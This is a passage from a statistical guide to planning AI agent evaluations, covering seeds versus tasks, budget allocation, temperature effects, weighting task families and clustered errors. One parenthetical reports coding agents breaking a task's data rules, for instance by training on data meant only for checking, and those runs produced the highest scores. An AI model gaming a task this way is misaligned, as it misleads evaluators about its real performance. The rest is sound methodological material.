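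This matters more in small studies. With 123 tasks, the half-width will typically fall within about 0.3 points of the target, and few decisions depend on the difference between 5.0 and 5.3. With the 31 tasks that a half-width of 10 points requires, it will typically be off by about 1.3 points. Small studies therefore have more reason to add the extra tasks, and they need proportionally more of them.

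### Checking the plan by simulation

The formula assumes a symmetric interval and an average that is close to normal. A team that will report a bootstrap interval can check both assumptions by simulating the main study from the pilot's data:

1. Choose K and start with the N that the formula gives.
2. Draw N tasks with replacement from the pilot's 40.
3. For each drawn task, draw K scores with replacement from A's five pilot scores, and K from B's.
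4. Calculate the N paired differences and their bootstrap interval, exactly as the main study will.
5. Record half the length of the interval.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 1,000 times and find the share of artificial studies that meet the target.
7. If the share is below 80%, raise N and start again from step 2.

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses the same stopping rule for medical studies, choosing the smallest N at which a given percentile of the interval widths, such as the 90th, is within the target. If the true share is 80%, an estimate from 1,000 artificial studies will usually fall between 77% and 83%, which is accurate enough for planning.

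Step 4 should copy the planned analysis in detail. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, averages the repeats of each task and then resamples tasks. A simulation that resampled single runs instead would recommend too few tasks for this analysis.

The simulation should also record how often the interval contains the pilot's average difference, which is the true effect in the simulation. Percentile intervals are too narrow when there are few tasks, so a planner who looks only at width would favor an unreliable interval.

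The more serious problem is that step 3 draws from a task's five pilot scores, which treats the pilot's success rate on that task as the true one. If A passed all five runs of some task, A will pass it in every artificial study, although its real success rate might be 80%. The simulation therefore counts luck in the pilot as a real difference between tasks, and adding seeds can't average it out.

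The simulation takes the whole 0.08 variance of the pilot's paired differences as task variance, although only half of it is. Resampling five scores also reproduces only four fifths of the run variance, or 0.16. The simulated variance is therefore about 0.08 + 0.16/K, when it should be 0.04 + 0.20/K:

| Seeds per task and condition | Correct number of tasks | Number from the simulation | Excess |
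|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 369 | 0% |
| 3 | 164 | 205 | 25% |
| 5 | 123 | 173 | 40% |
| 10 | 93 | 148 | 60% |

(Both columns use the expected variance, without the allowance for an 80% chance. Resampling only 40 tasks also loses a little of the variance between them, which lowers the simulation's figures by 1% to 2%.)

The error makes the plan call for too many tasks and makes repeats look less useful than they are. Going from one seed to ten actually cuts the number of tasks needed by three quarters, but the simulation shows a cut of only 60%. Miller's appendix has the same weakness because it estimates task variance directly from the average score on each task, so Miller asks for earlier data with many repeats per question. With the team's five seeds, that method would estimate the variance at 0.08 instead of 0.04, and the plan would call for 185 tasks instead of 123.

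One remedy is to move each task's pilot difference towards the average until the variance of the differences falls to the corrected 0.04. The simulation then draws new passes and failures from the adjusted success rates instead of reusing the pilot's scores.

Even a corrected simulation tests only the arithmetic and the choice of interval, because its artificial studies are based on the same data that supplied the formula's variances. Kotawala's check of the power formula against leaderboard results has the same limitation. If the team's 40 tasks happen to vary less than the tasks it will meet later, the formula will give too few tasks and the simulation will not reveal the error.

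## How many seeds, and how to divide a budget

To get a half-width of 5 points, the team can use 369 tasks with one seed each, 123 tasks with five seeds each, or something in between. The cheapest choice depends on what each task and each run costs, and on whether enough tasks exist.

### When only runs cost money

Mustahsan and colleagues consider an evaluator who has plenty of tasks but can afford only a fixed number of runs. Let B be the number of paired runs in the budget, where a paired run means running both conditions once on the same task. With N tasks and K seeds, B equals NK, and the variance of the average difference is

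(ω² + s²/K) / N = ω²/N + s²/B

The last term is the same however the evaluator divides the budget. The term ω²/N shrinks as N grows, so the best plan is to run as many tasks as possible once each. (Mustahsan and colleagues derive this for a single agent's score, but the algebra is the same for a difference.) With about 400 paired runs, the team's options would be:

| Tasks | Seeds per task and condition | Half-width |
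|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 133 | 3 | 5.6 points |
| 80 | 5 | 6.2 points |
| 40 | 10 | 7.6 points |

In Mustahsan and colleagues' example, spreading 400 runs over 100 questions gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over 10. Running 400 questions once each would lower it by a further 47%. The example assumes that task variance is five times run variance, a higher ratio than any in their results, but spreading the same number of runs over more tasks would lower the standard error at any ratio.

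### When tasks cost money too

Adding a task usually means finding or writing the problem, preparing its starting state, building a grader and checking that a correct solution passes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that for coding benchmarks, a new, verified problem costs more than a model's attempt at it.

Let c_task be the cost of one task and c_run the cost of one paired run. A study with N tasks and K seeds then costs N(c_task + K c_run). The number of tasks needed for a given half-width is proportional to ω² + s²/K, so the total cost is proportional to

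(c_task + K c_run)(ω² + s²/K) = c_task ω² + c_run s² + K c_run ω² + c_task s²/K

K appears only in the last two terms. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for K gives the best number of seeds:

K* = √(c_task s² / (c_run ω²))

More seeds per task are worthwhile when adding a task uses much more of the budget than adding a run, or when results vary more by chance between runs of the same task than the true effect varies between tasks.

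Suppose that a task costs the team twice as much as a paired run (another invented figure). Then K* = √(2 × 0.20 / 0.04) = √10, or about 3. Counting a paired run as one unit, the costs are:

| Seeds per task and condition | Tasks | Cost of tasks | Cost of runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 738 | 369 | 1,107 |
| 3 | 164 | 328 | 492 | 820 |
| 5 | 123 | 246 | 615 | 861 |
| 10 | 93 | 186 | 930 | 1,116 |

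One seed and ten seeds cost almost the same because each is a factor of √10 away from K*. Using half or twice the best number of seeds adds only about 12% to the total cost, so the team doesn't need to know its costs exactly. If a task turned out to cost eight units instead of two, the best choice would be six seeds, and using three would cost 14% more. If a task cost half a unit, the best choice would be two seeds, and using three would cost 7% more.

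Planners of clinical trials use the same formula, with patients in place of tasks and repeated measurements in place of runs. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* works through a trial in which each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The total cost falls from 12,180 units with one measurement per patient to 8,400 with four, then rises to 9,660 with eight. Three measurements cost 8,640, 3% more than the minimum.

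The cost of a run varies widely between agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* quotes leaderboard figures from April 2026 for a benchmark of web tasks. One agent cost $1,577 to test and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. The best number of seeds depends on the square root of the cost of a run, so a ninefold difference in cost changes it only threefold.

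The two conditions can also have different numbers of seeds. If planning made A's runs four times as expensive as B's, and the two had equal run variances, the best split would give B twice as many seeds as A. Compared with equal numbers of seeds for the same spending on runs, this split would lower the run variance of the average difference by only 10%, so equal numbers are usually good enough.

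### Why repeats are worth more in a comparison

Zhou and colleagues favor repeats much less than the team's figures suggest they should. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for the median model's score by only 14%, and by at most 23% for any model. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend doing two or three runs in a pilot and spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

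Their figures describe a single model's score, whose variance comes mostly from differences in problem difficulty. Pairing removes most of that variance. In the team's example, unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of the paired difference from 0.24 to 0.04 and narrow the interval by 59%.

Moving from one run per task to two lowers the total cost when a task costs more than 2ω²/s² runs. That threshold is about seven runs with Zhou and colleagues' variances, but only 0.4 paired runs for the team. (Zhou and colleagues give 3.5, the cost at which K* reaches 1, but the number of runs has to be whole.)

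Repeat runs are even less useful for a very consistent agent. The agent in *cua-speedrun* got the same result in all five runs on 48 of its 50 tasks. For estimating its success rate on similar tasks, a second run of each task would be worthwhile only if adding a new task used more of the budget than about 26 runs.

### When tasks run out

Often the team can't buy more tasks at any reasonable price, because a benchmark has a fixed size or a bug tracker contains only so many suitable bugs. Repeats are then the only way to gain precision. The seeds needed for a half-width of 5 points depend on the claim:

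| Tasks available | Seeds if tasks are random | Seeds if tasks are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No number is enough | 6 |
| 80 | 17 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 4 |
| 150 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 2 |

With 100 tasks, the team needs 8 seeds for a claim about similar tasks and 4 for a claim about only these 100. With 60 random tasks, the half-width stays above 5.06 points even with unlimited seeds, because the choice of tasks alone causes that much uncertainty. The team would have to find more tasks, accept a wider interval or limit its claim to the 60 tasks.

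As a task pool shrinks towards the minimum size, the number of repeats needed per task rises steeply. Cutting the pool from 100 tasks to 80 raises the total number of paired runs from 800 to 1,360.

If the tasks are fixed, the team can save runs by repeating the noisier tasks more. A task that an agent passes half the time needs far more repeats than one it always passes, because its results vary more from run to run. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) run every task a few times to estimate how noisy it is, then give more of the remaining runs to the noisier tasks. In tests with six Qwen models on 18 groups of questions, this lowered the variance of a model's score by an average of 12.8% with 8 runs per task and 33.6% with 64, which would shrink the half-width by about 7% and 19%.

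An evaluator who does this can't simply average all the runs on each task. If an agent passes every early run of a task by luck, the task looks reliable and gets few further runs, so the lucky runs keep most of their weight. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by averaging the early and later runs separately and fixing the weight of each average in advance.

Unequal repeats help much less when the tasks are random, because they leave task variance unchanged. In the team's plan with 100 tasks and eight seeds, lowering the run variance by 12.8% would narrow the interval by only 2.5%.

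### Repeating all of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues evaluated 12 configurations on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The configurations combined three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two agent programs and two temperatures.

The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation of its ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Results on individual tasks were far less stable. DeepSWE-preview in one of the programs solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Given five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times.

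From these standard deviations, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete runs of the benchmark each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement:

| Improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 points | Standard deviation 1.5 points | Standard deviation 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median standard deviation, an evaluator needs 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. An improvement of 2 or 3 points measured from one run of each agent could easily be luck.

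This calculation holds the 500 tasks fixed. In the formula n = 2 × (2.80σ/Δ)², Δ is the improvement and σ is the standard deviation of a score across repeats of the same tasks, so the formula doesn't include variance between tasks. The result applies to whether one agent is better on these 500 tasks, and enough runs can answer that as precisely as the evaluator likes.

For a claim about similar tasks, the precision has a limit. A standard deviation of 1.5 points for each agent corresponds to a run variance s² of about 0.225 for the difference on one task, close to the team's 0.20. If ω² were 0.04, as in the team's example, the half-widths would be:

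| Runs per agent | These 500 tasks | Tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 36 | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.75 points |

Nine runs would then give only about a 42% chance of detecting a true average improvement of 2 points on tasks like these. For an improvement of 1 point, even unlimited runs would give only a 20% chance. Reaching an 80% chance would take more than 3,000 tasks.

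The gap is smaller for nearly identical agents. When Wang compared two versions of a model on this benchmark, task variance was only about 1/36 of run variance. With that ratio, nine runs would have about a 72% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement on similar tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues' run counts are therefore a reasonable guide for small changes to one agent, but too optimistic for comparing agents with different strengths.

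### Repeating one task 52 times

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, instead studied a single task in depth. A coding agent tries to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. The score, AUC, is the chance that the finished program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scores 0.715.

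The researchers combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The average scores of the pairings differed by at most 0.0095, whereas repeats of a single pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107. (These figures leave out 10 of the 312 runs because the agent broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on data meant only for checking. Those ten included the seven highest scores.)

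Small comparisons therefore often gave the wrong winner. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the agent with the lower overall average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The error rate was highest for agents that were almost equally good, where a wrong choice makes little difference, but even at the widest gap it was 28%, which is still high.

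They then ran the same three agents on a larger model, again 52 times each. The larger model's average was 0.0091 higher, or seven standard errors, so it almost certainly did better on this task. Yet in a comparison of one run each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time. If scores are roughly normal, this would fall to about 14% with three runs each and 3% with ten.

| Difference to detect | Size | Runs needed of each |
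|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two agents on the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Two agents on the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

These counts give an 80% chance of a significant result if the observed differences are the true ones. Someone who only wants a good program needs far fewer runs. Keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model.

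With only one task (N = 1), more repeats cannot show how the difference varies between tasks. When the researchers made a modest change to the data, testing the same programs on flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027. They say their study doesn't settle whether designs with many tasks and few runs per task are adequate. In such designs, luck averages out over tasks as well as repeats, so 21 runs per task is not a sensible target for 100 tasks.

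The success rate on a single task can remain uncertain after many repeats, even when the results all agree. In *WingBench* (2026), which tests agents on designing aircraft wings, each method attempts each task ten times. If all ten attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate still runs from 69% to 100%.

### Why the team needs at least two seeds somewhere

An evaluator estimates run variance by comparing repeated runs of the same condition on the same task, which requires at least two seeds. Without that estimate, they can't calculate K* or an interval for the tasks tested.

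Even a large number of runs can't show how much results would vary in a rerun unless some of them are repeats. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) reports 1,080 runs of general-purpose agents on 24 tasks. The runs cover different models, devices and conditions, but none repeats a configuration on the same task under identical conditions. The paper acknowledges that rerun variation therefore can't be estimated from its data.

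*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how misleading single runs can be. It describes a system of several agents that together suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers reran the system on 624 patients with one agent removed at a time. The removed agents act only after the system has ranked the possible diseases, so removing them couldn't affect the ranking. The share of patients whose correct disease ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. A reader who didn't know how the system worked might have concluded that one agent was harmful. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.063, just short of significance.

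Two seeds per task are enough to estimate run variance usefully if the estimate is averaged over many tasks, but two runs of a single task give very little information. Zhou and colleagues tested this by using two or three runs on half of their problems to predict how much repeats would help on the other half. They predicted the largest factor by which repeats could reduce the variance of a model's score, which was 1.34 for the median model. Predictions from two or three runs were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.16 for predictions from all five runs.

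A second seed can cover only some of the tasks. Cheng and colleagues propose running every task once and repeating a random subset. In their example, an evaluator with 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs repeats 220 tasks. If the two runs of those tasks rarely disagree, the score would probably change little with more repeats, which justifies a narrower interval for the tasks tested. On data from 16 model configurations, the intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from choosing 1,100 runs at random from a full set of five per task.

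The evaluator has to choose the subset at random before seeing any results. Repeating only the failures, for example, would miss the tasks that an agent passed by luck. If the evaluator runs 369 tasks with one seed, running a second seed on 92 of them would add 25% to the cost of runs and provide an estimate of s².

### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

Miller shows that setting the temperature to 0 to remove run variance can instead turn it into task variance, which repeats can't reduce. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right on every run.

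| | Task variance | Run variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Temperature 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

With one run per question, the evaluator gains nothing by setting the temperature to 0, since the total variance is the same as at ordinary temperature. With many runs, the variance could fall to 1/12 at ordinary temperature but stays at 1/4 at temperature 0. If temperature 0 had the same effect on the team's paired differences, the team would need 369 tasks at that temperature, however many seeds it used. Five seeds at ordinary temperature would reduce this to 123.

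Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, observed a similar shift in language models that choose the better of two answers. They asked a Qwen model to make the same choices under 48 differently worded prompts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced their measure of disagreement between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but the variation due to prompt wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The experiment varied prompts rather than tasks, so it doesn't show how large the shift would be between an agent's tasks.

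Setting the temperature to 0 may not even make agents' scores steadier. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between repeats rose for four of the six combinations of model and agent program and fell for none. Ten runs give only a rough standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. The effect on success rates was much clearer. DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one program and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. An evaluator who lowered the temperature to run fewer seeds would have measured a much weaker agent than the one people use.

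Temperature 0 helps more with short answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judging model changed its verdict 2.8% of the time at temperature 0, down from 13.3%, and another did so 7.9% of the time, down from 13.9%.

An evaluator may also believe that the temperature is 0 when it isn't. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, setting a temperature in a request to Claude Opus 4.7 has no effect. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, lists some reasoning models under temperature 0 although they ran at their default temperature, and marks those results with an asterisk.

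## Balancing task families

The calculations so far treat the team's tasks as one pool. But the tasks come from four families, and planning may help more in some than in others. The team therefore has to decide how many tasks to take from each family and how much each family counts in the overall result. With three seeds per task and condition, the invented example has these figures:

| Task family | Effect of planning | Standard deviation of the paired differences |
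|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 0.15 |
| 2 | 6 points | 0.25 |
| 3 | 13 points | 0.35 |
| 4 | 19 points | 0.45 |

### What the overall effect averages over

The overall effect is a weighted average of the family effects, with weights that add up to 1. The data can't supply the weights, because they depend on what the team wants to know. Three common choices give three different answers (the unequal weights are also invented):

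| Weights | Families 1 to 4 | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 10.0 points |
| By number of tasks available | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 6.0 points |
| By how often users need such work | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 12.9 points |

Equal weights suit a team that cares about each kind of work equally. Weighting families by how often users do each kind of work predicts the benefit to users, if the team knows those frequencies. Averaging over all tasks weights each family by its number of tasks by default. This is the hardest choice to defend, since a family may be large only because its tasks were easy to collect. The team had decided that a gain of 12 points would clearly justify the cost of planning, so the choice of weights alone could determine whether it uses planning. It should choose the weights before it sees the effect in each family.

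Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, while weighting the two domains equally gives 65.5%. Luettgau and colleagues call the first kind of average an overestimate. It is accurate for someone who asks about five reasoning questions for every coding question, but benchmark sizes are a poor guide to what people ask.

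Some evaluators compromise between weighting tasks equally and weighting families equally. The research non-profit METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the AI succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times as much under equal task weights. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, keep this weighting when they refit the data because tasks in one family tend to behave alike.

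An average can hide differences between families, whatever the weights. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no model was consistently best in every scenario, though some led the overall ranking. The team should report the four family effects as well as the average.

### Dividing 160 tasks between the families

If *w* is a family's weight, σ the standard deviation of its paired differences and *n* its number of tasks, the variance of the overall effect is the sum over families of

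*w*²σ²/*n*

With equal weights and 40 tasks in each family, this gives a half-width of 4.96 points. Drawing 160 tasks at random from the mixed pool would give 5.06 points, because the number of tasks from the families where planning helps most would also vary by chance.

The team could lower the variance by taking more of its tasks from the noisier families. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, one more task reduces a family's part of the variance by *w*²σ²/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With 40 tasks in every family, an extra task in family 4 therefore lowers the variance nine times as much as one in family 1. Moving tasks to the noisier families until an extra task would lower the variance equally in every family leads to Neyman allocation, in which each family's share of the tasks is proportional to *w*σ. This division gives the smallest possible variance for a fixed number of tasks.

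| Family | Tasks, equal | Half-width for this family | Tasks, Neyman | Half-width for this family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.6 points | 20 | 6.6 points |
| 2 | 40 | 7.7 points | 33 | 8.5 points |
| 3 | 40 | 10.8 points | 47 | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 40 | 13.9 points | 60 | 11.4 points |
| Overall | 160 | 4.96 points | 160 | 4.65 points |

Neyman allocation narrows the overall interval by 6% but widens the steadiest family's interval from 4.6 to 6.6 points. It also changes how the team has to compute the overall result. If the team averages all 160 paired differences together, family 4 will count three times as much as family 1, and the result will be 12.4 points instead of 10. The team has to average within each family first and then apply its family weights.

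Neither plan measures the effect in each family precisely. For a half-width of 5 points in every family, the team would need 35, 97, 189 and 312 tasks, or about 630 in all, four times as many as it needs for the overall effect.

For an overall half-width of 5 points, equal numbers of tasks per family require about 158 tasks in total, and Neyman allocation requires about 139. The 19 extra tasks seem worth running here. With equal numbers, the intervals for the two steadier families are narrower, the plain average is the right one to use, and the team doesn't have to rely on estimated standard deviations. Neyman allocation is more useful when one family is far noisier than the rest. If three families had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the fourth 0.45, equal numbers would require 2.3 times as many tasks as Neyman allocation.

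Equal numbers of tasks per family are also a poor choice when the weights are very unequal. With the weights by use from the table above, 40 tasks per family would give an overall half-width of 6.7 points, compared with 5.4 for Neyman allocation. The team could get most of this improvement without knowing the variances by taking tasks in proportion to the weights (16, 32, 48 and 64), which gives a half-width of 5.6 points.

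The gains are modest on real data too. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimated one model's score on groups of questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark, using a smaller model to guess how variable each group was. Drawing equal numbers of questions per group reduced the mean squared error to 90.9% of its value under random sampling, and the approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%. Switching from equal numbers to the approximate Neyman allocation would narrow an interval by about 4%.

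### When the standard deviations come from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires the true standard deviations, but the team has only estimates from ten pilot tasks per family. If the paired differences are roughly normal, such an estimate is typically off by about 24%. Allocating the 160 tasks by these estimates would give an average half-width of about 4.75 points, instead of 4.65 with the true values, and so lose a third of the advantage over equal numbers. If the four families were equally noisy, their pilot estimates would still differ, and allocating by them would raise the variance by about 5% compared with equal numbers.

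Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found the same weakness in experiments with a treatment and a control group. With a small pilot, Neyman allocation can be less precise than an even split, particularly when the two groups have similar variances or outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are fairly common. Paired differences between similar agents are often heavy-tailed in this sense, because most tasks are ties and a few show a large difference.

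Ties can also make a family's paired differences appear not to vary. If the pilot had used three seeds, all ten paired differences in family 1 would be zero at least 10% of the time. In those cases, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, and Neyman allocation would assign the family no tasks. Shen and colleagues note that *TS-Neyman* reports severe failures of this kind when a rule treats the estimates from a sparse pilot as exact.

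One remedy is to keep the estimated standard deviations above zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which plans how many of a model's answers people should check, starts with ten answers from each group and adds half a correct answer and half an incorrect one to the count. If all ten are correct, the group's estimated standard deviation is 0.21 instead of 0. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) treats any plan that leaves a needed group unobserved as infinitely bad. Its rule for grouped experiments lies between representative sampling and Neyman allocation, and approaches Neyman allocation as the pilot grows.

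The team could also go halfway, with 30, 37, 43 and 50 tasks. If the pilot's standard deviations were right, this would achieve about 70% of the possible gain, with an overall half-width of 4.74 points. The steadiest family's half-width would be 5.4 points instead of 6.6.

### These four families, or families like these

All of these half-widths treat the four families as fixed, so they apply to the average effect across those families on new tasks of the same kinds. To get a bootstrap interval for this average, the team resamples tasks within each family, keeps the number of tasks per family constant, and averages the four family means in every resample.

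D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, make this choice for DigiWorld, a benchmark of 387 task templates in 15 mobile apps. They chose the apps deliberately, so they treat them as fixed and give each one equal weight. Each template can run with different data, visual themes and starting screens. In a simulation with settings taken from the benchmark, they tested what happens when the bootstrap leaves out a source of variation:

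| What the bootstrap resamples within each app | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations (data, theme, starting screen) | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and task templates | 95% |

Resampling at every level can count random variation between runs twice, as it does when resampling tasks and seeds. The effect is probably small here, because nearly every configuration either passed all its runs or failed them all.

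If the team wants to claim that planning helps on coding work in general, it has to treat the four families as a sample from a larger set. A repeat of the study would then use different families, so the bootstrap should draw whole families with replacement. With four families there are only 35 distinct resamples. Even if the team knew all four effects exactly, the percentile interval of 4 to 16 points would be far too narrow for a sample of four.

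The *t* interval allows for there being only four families. Their effects have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so the average effect has a standard error of 3.8. The *t* multiplier is 3.18, which gives an interval of 10 ± 12 points. This interval includes zero, and adding tasks to each family would leave it about this wide, because more tasks from the same families give no information about other families.

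The remedy is more families. Suppose that true effects vary between families with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that paired differences within a family vary as much as they do on average in the example. A half-width of 5 points then requires:

| Tasks per family | Families | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 270 |
| 40 | 16 | 640 |
| Unlimited | 12 | – |

Choosing between more families and more tasks per family is like choosing between more tasks and more seeds per task. Many families with a few tasks each are better than a few large families, unless each new family takes a lot of work to set up.

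METR treats its task families as a random sample, which is reasonable because it has about 80 of them. Its bootstrap draws families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and the resulting intervals for a time horizon often extend a factor of two in both directions. The method is less reliable on parts of the data that cover few families. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) resampled families in two public releases of METR's results. In the newer release, every model had results from at least 63 families, but in the older one some models had results from as few as five.

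*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the hierarchical bootstrap, the kind METR uses, from the cluster bootstrap, which keeps everything inside each drawn group. It describes the hierarchical bootstrap as more conservative because it reflects variation both between and within groups. With many groups, though, its extra resampling stages count the variation within groups twice, so the cluster bootstrap is enough.

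The team will use planning on the same kinds of work, so it treats these four task families as fixed and limits its claim to them.

### Tasks that share a source

Some tasks within a family may be even more closely related. Two bugs may come from the same faulty module, or a benchmark may contain one question in ten languages. If planning helps with one of these tasks, it probably helps with the others too, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks.

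Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this situation, where a cluster is a set of tasks from one source. To calculate the standard error, the evaluator subtracts the average paired difference from each paired difference and adds up these deviations within each cluster. The evaluator then squares the cluster totals, adds up the squares, takes the square root, and divides the result by the number of tasks.

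Suppose four tasks have deviations of 40, 40, −40 and −40 points. If all four are unrelated, each is its own cluster, and the standard error is √(4 × 40²) / 4 = 20 points. If the first two share a source and the last two share another, the cluster totals are 80 and −80, and the standard error is √(2 × 80²) / 4, or about 28 points. Two unrelated tasks with deviations of 40 and −40 would give the same standard error, because each pair behaves like one task counted twice.

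Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. The last column, worked out from Miller's ratios, shows how many unrelated questions would give the same precision:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error compared with naive | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
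| MGSM (the same problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 700 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly four times as many questions as MGSM, but because questions within each benchmark are related, its effective sample size is only about 1.5 times as large. RACE-H has three or four questions per passage, and this grouping reduces its effective sample size only a little.

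These ratios apply to a single model's score. Pairing removes the difficulty that both conditions share, so the ratio for a comparison may be smaller. The team should calculate it from the paired differences, measuring each one's deviation from its family's average. Suppose the team's 160 tasks were 80 sets of two near-duplicates, and the paired differences for the two tasks in each set had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 1.5 times as large, and the half-width would rise from 5.0 to 6.1 points.

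A pilot can reveal this only if it includes related tasks, so Miller advises drawing whole clusters when estimating variances from a subset of questions. A team with plenty of sources can avoid the problem by taking one task from each.

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many clusters. If the team treated its four families as clusters and used the multiplier of 1.96, it would get a half-width of 6.4 points, about half that of the *t* interval.

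### Partial pooling for small families

A family with few tasks gives a noisy estimate of its own effect. The team could ignore the differences between families and use the overall average for all of them, or it could trust each family's own estimate. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each family's estimate towards the average, and moves noisy estimates further. In its simplest form, the family's own estimate gets the weight

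τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

and the overall average gets the rest. Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between families. With τ = 7.5 points and an overall average of 10, the example gives:

| Family | Tasks | Own estimate | Weight on own estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 points | 0.91 | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 40 | 19 points | 0.53 | 14.7 points |
| 4 | 10 | 19 points | 0.22 | 12.0 points |

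Family 1's estimate is precise, so partial pooling hardly changes it. Family 4 has only ten tasks, so its estimate of 19 points could easily be luck, and pooling moves it most of the way to the average. This shrinkage introduces bias. If planning really does have an unusual effect in one small family, partial pooling will understate how unusual it is.

HiBayES does this with a Bayesian model that estimates τ and the family effects together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for agent evaluations with fewer than 20 results per group, where they consider the usual formulas unreliable. The evaluator has to choose a prior for the variation between groups, and this choice matters when there are few groups. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior implies that success rates near 50% differ between domains by only 2 or 3 points. The thousands of answers in that example far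 outweighed the prior, and the estimates stayed at 47% and 84%. With four families of ten tasks, a prior that narrow would make the family estimates almost equal. The team should repeat the analysis with a wider prior to see whether its conclusions change.

A follow-up presented at ICML 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared such models with the cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. The Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This is useful when runs are expensive, but it doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because pulling estimates towards a common value makes them steadier even if that value is wrong.

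### Covering the families in a partial run

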